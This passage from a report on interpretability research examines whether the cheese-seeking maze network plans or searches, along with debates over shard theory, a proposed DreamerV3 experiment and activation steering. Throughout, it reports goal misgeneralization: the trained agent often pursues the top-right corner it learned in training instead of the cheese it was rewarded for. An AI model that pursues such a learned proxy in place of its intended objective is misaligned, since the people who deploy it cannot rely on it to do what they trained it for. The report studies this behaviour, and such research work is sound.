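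The researchers call these results preliminary, and in two of the four levels they plotted, the plan was still wrong after ten pairs. But a convolutional network without memory can apparently build a plan from layer to layer. This network had more than three times as many convolutions as the cheese network, and its boards were about a tenth the size of the largest mazes.

### Which tests the maze network has had

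*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists eight signs of planning in networks like DRC. Some of them, such as a plan stored in memory cells, apply only to that design. Others would make sense for almost any network:

| Test | Sokoban (DRC) | Chess | Cheese maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a probe read later moves? | Yes | Yes | Probes looked for the cheese and its distance |
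| Does editing the plan change the route? | Yes | Disrupting a later move changes the first | Edits changed the destination |
| Does the network compare alternatives? | Yes | Some evidence | Behaviour shows the choice, but not how the network makes it |
| Does the plan change when a route is blocked? | Yes | Not tested in this form | One study moved a wall and compared the late layers |
| Does more computation help? | Yes | Not in a single pass | Not possible |

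The last gap exists because the maze network has no memory, so it cannot use waiting time to improve a plan. Researchers could instead reduce its computation by skipping the last pairs of convolutions and letting the dense layers choose a move. If the network builds routes step by step, this should do the most harm at forks where the correct branch depends on distant parts of the maze.

Because the mazes have no loops, researchers cannot test whether an edit sends the mouse to the same cheese by a longer route. At a decision square, however, they could use the method from chess and disrupt the activations along the corridor to the cheese. If the network compares the two branches, the mouse should become more likely to turn towards the corner.

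The other gaps exist because the maze studies described above examined how the network represents the cheese and the direction of the next step, but not the route from that step to the cheese. Researchers could look for a route by recording where the mouse goes from each square and fitting probes to predict this from each layer's activations. Walls alone determine most moves in a corridor, so the probes should be tested at forks some distance ahead of the mouse and compared with probes fitted to an untrained network.

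If the probes could predict the mouse's turns at distant forks, and editing those predictions changed its first step, that would be strong evidence of planning. If the probes failed, that would be weaker evidence for heuristics, since the network could represent a route in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

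## What the maze network shows about goal pursuit without search

Nobody has published such tests on the maze network, so how it finds its way is still unknown. People have still drawn conflicting conclusions from it. Some take the mouse as evidence that agents can pursue goals competently without search, while others take it as evidence that agents need search to pursue goals coherently. Some readers think the network is too simple to support either view.

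### The mouse as a counterexample

A single agent that competently pursued goals in unfamiliar conditions without search would show that such pursuit doesn't require search. The mouse looks like a candidate. In new mazes, with the cheese in places it had never appeared during training, the mouse usually reached the cheese. When it didn't, it mostly went to the top right.

The argument also depends on the premise that the network does not search, which no experiment has shown. The network's fifteen layers could be enough for a short or compressed search, and Bush and colleagues found signs of planning even in a network without memory. Mini and colleagues describe the maze network's goal representations as redundant, distributed and retargetable, but a network that planned its routes could have all these properties.

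The conditions were also unfamiliar in only one respect, since the walls followed the same pattern as in training. The closest thing to a test with unfamiliar walls is the 2024 experiment without inner walls. There, the mouse headed for the upper right only when it was near an edge or a corner. A mouse that searched for routes to the corner should find an empty room easier than a maze, unless its search depended on the usual pattern of walls. The result therefore makes search a little less likely, but it also makes the mouse a weaker example of competence in unfamiliar conditions.

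At most, the mouse supports the narrower claim that a network can choose between destinations in new conditions without comparing them by a fixed objective. People who expect capable agents to search could accept this, since choosing between two branches takes little computation.

Shard theory does not depend on the broader argument. When a reader of the post by Mini and colleagues could not see what the work had to do with shard theory, Turner listed the theory's claims about contexts and past rewards, and added that each goal consists of smaller parts that researchers can influence separately. He wrote that his team had looked for shards and that he thought they had found them. None of these claims is about how an agent reaches a goal once the goal is active.

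Another critic objected that shard theory was too informal to test and that nothing in it seemed to rule out shards that were themselves small agents with their own utility functions. If a shard can be an agent, it can also contain a search, so evidence for shards is not evidence against search. Turner agreed that the theory needed more precision but said that people could still grade his predictions. One was that the mouse would sometimes pursue the cheese and sometimes go to the top-right 5×5 squares. This came true, but the prediction was so loose that it would have been hard to get wrong. He had also predicted that the mouse would tend to go to those squares and look for cheese once it was there. This fits the results less well, because the mouse reached the cheese in 71% of the mazes where doing so meant leaving the route to the corner.

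### Where the mouse ends up from other squares

Under Alex Flint's definition, a system is optimizing if it tends towards a small set of outcomes from many starting points, whatever goes on inside it. The mouse could therefore be an optimizer that does not search. We can use the vector fields to check whether it meets this definition, because they cover every open square.

To simplify, suppose the mouse always makes its most probable move. In a maze without loops it cannot walk in circles, so it must reach the cheese, stop on some square, or step back and forth between two neighbouring squares for ever. Every starting square therefore leads to exactly one endpoint. Here is how the small maze from the start of the report might divide, with "x" on squares from which the mouse ends in the corner and "c" on squares from which it ends at the cheese:

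```
x x x x x x X
x # x # # # x
x # x # x x x
# # x # # # #
x x x x c # c
x # # # c # c
x x x # c c C
```

The mouse ends in the corner from 24 squares and at the cheese from 7.

Two endpoints for 31 squares is far fewer than chance would produce. If we ignore the cheese and suppose every arrow points to a random open neighbour, an endpoint is a pair of neighbours that point at each other. Each pair of neighbours consists of a square that the maze generator starts from and an opening, which always has exactly two open neighbours. If the generator's square has d open neighbours, the pair point at each other with probability 1/d × 1/2. The square belongs to d such pairs, so it contributes half an endpoint on average, whatever d is. The small maze has 16 of these squares, so it would have 8 endpoints on average. A 25×25 maze has 169, so it would have about 84.

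For a more demanding comparison, suppose the mouse follows a simple rule. It goes up if it can, otherwise right, and stops if it can do neither. In the small maze, this rule takes the mouse from its usual start to the corner. But from eight other squares, the mouse gets stuck in one of three places, such as the end of the short passage to the right of the start. If we recorded only runs from the usual start, we couldn't tell this rule from a general ability to find the corner.

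In the published vector fields, the mouse does better than this rule. In two of them, the arrows right next to the cheese lead to it and nearly all the others lead to the top centre of the maze, so the mouse must be able to leave side branches that point the wrong way. But the researchers selected these plots and have not published a count of endpoints over random mazes. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* reports that the mouse very rarely gets stuck in an unexpected part of the maze, but gives no figure.

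*Backward Learning for Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2023) tested a different maze agent more thoroughly. The agent started from every square of a 20×20 maze five times, and a run counted as successful only if its path was at most 1.5 times the shortest distance, which excluded goals reached by chance. The agent reached its goals from almost every square, up to 37 steps away.

For the cheese network, one could calculate the result without running any episodes. Let p(a|u) be the probability of action a when the mouse is on square u, and let u_a be the square to which that action takes it. The probability of reaching the cheese from u within t steps is then

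h_t(u) = sum over all actions a of p(a|u) · h_(t−1)(u_a),

where h is always 1 on the cheese and h_0 is 0 everywhere else. Repeating this 500 times covers a whole episode, and even the largest maze requires only 336 runs of the network, one for each square without cheese. The result would be a map of how far the pull of the cheese reaches and how sharply it ends.

If the published plots are typical, the mouse counts as an optimizing system by Flint's definition, with one or two places as its targets in most mazes. But its pursuit of the cheese is robust only within a certain area. In the example above, moving the mouse one square can change its destination. The definition ignores internal workings, so meeting it would show that the mouse pursues its targets reliably, but not whether it uses search to do so.

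### Patchy pursuit

The same behaviour can support the opposite conclusion, that an agent may need to search for ways to achieve a fixed objective in order to pursue a goal coherently. The mouse pursues the cheese in some places and ignores it in others, as one would expect of an agent that does no such search.

The network's patchy pursuit of the cheese is weak evidence that it does not search, unless a searching network would have been unlikely to behave that way. If a network without search had a 90% chance of being patchy, and a searching network with the same training had a 60% chance, then seeing patchy behaviour would multiply the odds that the network does not search by only 1.5. Even if it were settled that the network does not search, it would be a single example, and the argument holds only if every network without search is patchy.

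A probability as high as 60% is plausible for the searching network. Its objective could assign less value to cheese far from the corner, and training would not have corrected this because all the cheese was near the corner during training.

Later experiments suggest that the training mazes matter a great deal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested trained mice on 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese. When they displaced the cheese in a larger share of training mazes, or chose those mazes by a better method, the mouse collected the cheese in more of the test mazes. They show only one of eight trained mice for each setting, but the trend is clear. These changes in training made the mice more coherent by degrees, without an added planner or memory.

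Someone who thinks coherence requires search could reply that the more varied mazes taught the network to search. Nobody seems to have examined the inside of the retrained networks to check. A reader of the original team's statistical analysis suggested comparing networks trained with small and large cheese regions to see whether their internals change abruptly at some point. A sudden internal change that coincided with consistent cheese-seeking would support the case for search. A gradual change would look more like a heuristic that spreads to more situations.

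It is unclear how patchy the mouse's cheese-seeking is within a single maze. The original team had the impression that its chance of getting the cheese changes smoothly with distance. In the experiments in empty mazes, the cheese had almost no effect beyond a certain distance, and within that distance its effect grew rapidly as the mouse got closer. These observations could both be right. If every maze has a sharp boundary but at a different distance, the average over thousands of mazes will still be smooth. The map of probabilities described above would show what happens in each maze.

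### Is the network too simple?

In April 2023, a reader commented on the team's statistical analysis that the research on the network's internals was interesting, but that the network seemed too weak to reveal much about how smarter agents make decisions. The reader expected that as performance improved, "it is trying to get the cheese" would describe the mouse more simply and accurately than a description in terms of shards. For AI in general, the reader predicted that goal-based descriptions would become the better ones at or below human-level ability.

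Turner replied that the network was strong enough for its task, since even a network with a quarter as many channels had learned to get the cheese. He had considered it very capable based on the recordings and reward curves, and he doubted that anyone would have called it too weak before seeing the results. These points show that the network had enough capacity, but not that its task was hard. Another reader suggested that the task's simplicity was a bigger limitation than the network's size.

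Turner also objected to the contrast between shards and goals, because he thought an agent made of shards could still weigh the consequences of its actions. He thought shard-based descriptions fit both humans and GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, better than goal-based ones, and he offered to bet on it.

Such a bet would be hard to settle, because the two descriptions agree wherever an agent succeeds. For the n = 5 network, the prediction that it always gets the cheese is correct in 71.4% of the test mazes, and using three distances raises this to 82.4%. If a better-trained mouse got the cheese 99% of the time, knowing the context could improve the prediction by at most one percentage point. The simple description would then win even if the mouse still worked through shards. The reader argued from this that the findings matter only for a mouse that often misses the cheese, a condition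 that seemed fragile and artificial. But an agent that always succeeds in one set of tests may fail in another, and those failures help to show which description fits.

A reader in the same discussion predicted that even a slight change to the training might produce a mouse that simply finds cheese. Turner expected that many slight changes would not. Experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues partly support both predictions. Displacing the cheese in 1% of training mazes was enough to produce a cheese-finding mouse when the program chose mazes by regret, but not in ordinary training.

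The reader also proposed training a mouse with cheese in both the top-right and the bottom-right 5×5 squares, and predicted that it would find cheese elsewhere much more often than the original mouse did, and more often than the n = 6 network. Asked what shard theory predicted for the failures, Turner guessed that the mouse would follow some path far to the right and end up either high or low in the maze. He was unsure whether it would have one shard for going right or a separate shard for each corner. Both would lead to much the same endpoints, so telling them apart would require examining the network's internals.

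*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* makes a much broader version of the objection, in a passage that does not discuss the maze network. It describes a hypothetical researcher who studies a chess program for a long time and then decides that it is too simple to be relevant. The post suggests that this researcher should consider the general lesson that systems unlike minds reveal little of what one needs to know about minds.

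One small network that pursued a goal coherently without search would be enough to refute the claim that coherent pursuit always requires search, but it would not show that capable agents will do without search. In the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, search becomes more useful as the situations an agent faces become more varied, which is a reason to expect capable agents to differ from the maze network. Even a perfectly coherent mouse that did not search would therefore be little evidence against the view that search is necessary only in varied environments.

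### The DreamerV3 proposal

The reader proposed training DreamerV3 on the same mazes to test the prediction about stronger agents. DreamerV3 is a reinforcement-learning system with three networks: a world model that learns to predict what will happen next, a critic that estimates future reward, and an actor that chooses the moves. The actor learns from episodes generated by the world model, so it can get more training from the same amount of experience in the mazes.

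The reader started from the n = 5 network's success rate of 69%, the figure from the team's first analysis. Turner had looked at only a few figures from the DreamerV3 paper and did not give numerical odds. Their expectations were as follows:

| Outcome | Reader | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 learns the training task faster | Yes | Yes |
| It gets the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes | Even odds | Would be somewhat surprised |
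| It gets the cheese in more than 99% | 20% | Would be very surprised |
| Subtracting a cheese vector works | Expected something similar to work | Probably, if the network has the same convolutional design |
| The same distances predict its failures | Mostly not | Gave no prediction |

Turner made one exception, saying he would regard DreamerV3 as a substantially different case if it used its world model to plan while choosing a move. The reader answered that DreamerV3 does no tree search at that stage and that its actor only receives the world model's internal state as input.

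The 90% threshold is more demanding than it may seem, because the original figure came from mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, about half of all random mazes. A mouse that reached the cheese in 90% of those mazes and in all of the others would reach it in about 95% of random mazes overall. That is roughly what the reader predicted for the n = 15 network, whose training region had nine times the area.

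Nobody seems to have published the experiment, although the reader offered a small bounty and pointed out that the necessary code was already available. The agent in *Backward Learning for Goal-Conditioned Policies* is similar in some respects, since it uses a world model and sees its maze as a 64×64-pixel image. But its designers specify its goals directly, so its success does not show which goal it would have inferred from rewards. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* presents Dreamer 4, a later agent that learned purely from existing recordings to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft, which takes sequences of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Training inside a world model can therefore produce competent behaviour over very long sequences of actions, but Dreamer 4's result does not show what such an agent does when a familiar target appears in an unfamiliar place.

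DreamerV3 would face the same ambiguity as the original network. Its world model has to learn which events bring reward, and in training these would all occur near the top-right corner. It might learn that touching cheese brings reward anywhere, or only near the corner. Even if it learned the former, the actor would train mostly in imagined versions of the training mazes, where the cheese is never far from the corner.

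A success rate above 90% would support the reader's view that better training methods produce agents with simpler goals. It would not show that the actor searches, because the actor could have learned a broader set of heuristics from its imagined practice. Turner also thought the result would not matter much for shard theory as applied to language models. He noted that the most capable systems of the time often used PPO or something like it and improved largely through more data and parameters.

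### Later assessments

Comments on the project since 2023 have mostly concerned its method of editing activations. After seeing the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, Turner gave a 60% probability that a similar technique could quickly change the values of language models without retraining them. In 2024, after Anthropic released a version of its language model Claude edited to be preoccupied with the Golden Gate Bridge, he returned to the post by Mini and colleagues to claim credit for this forecast. The success of such edits in language models supports his judgement of the method, but it is not evidence about whether the mouse searches.

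A commenter gave a less favourable assessment in November 2025, in the discussion under *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. The commenter, who appears to be the post's author, TsviBT, compared aligning advanced AI to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In this analogy, research like that on cheese vectors corresponds to mixing random substances. It will not get anyone to the moon, but it is in roughly the right area, because someone might discover substances that react, then explosives and eventually rocket fuel.

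The same commenter wrote that research has barely addressed basic questions such as what values are. The maze network is a small example of this difficulty. Researchers could read and change every activation in it but still disagreed about whether channel 55 held a belief about the cheese or part of a motivation to seek it.
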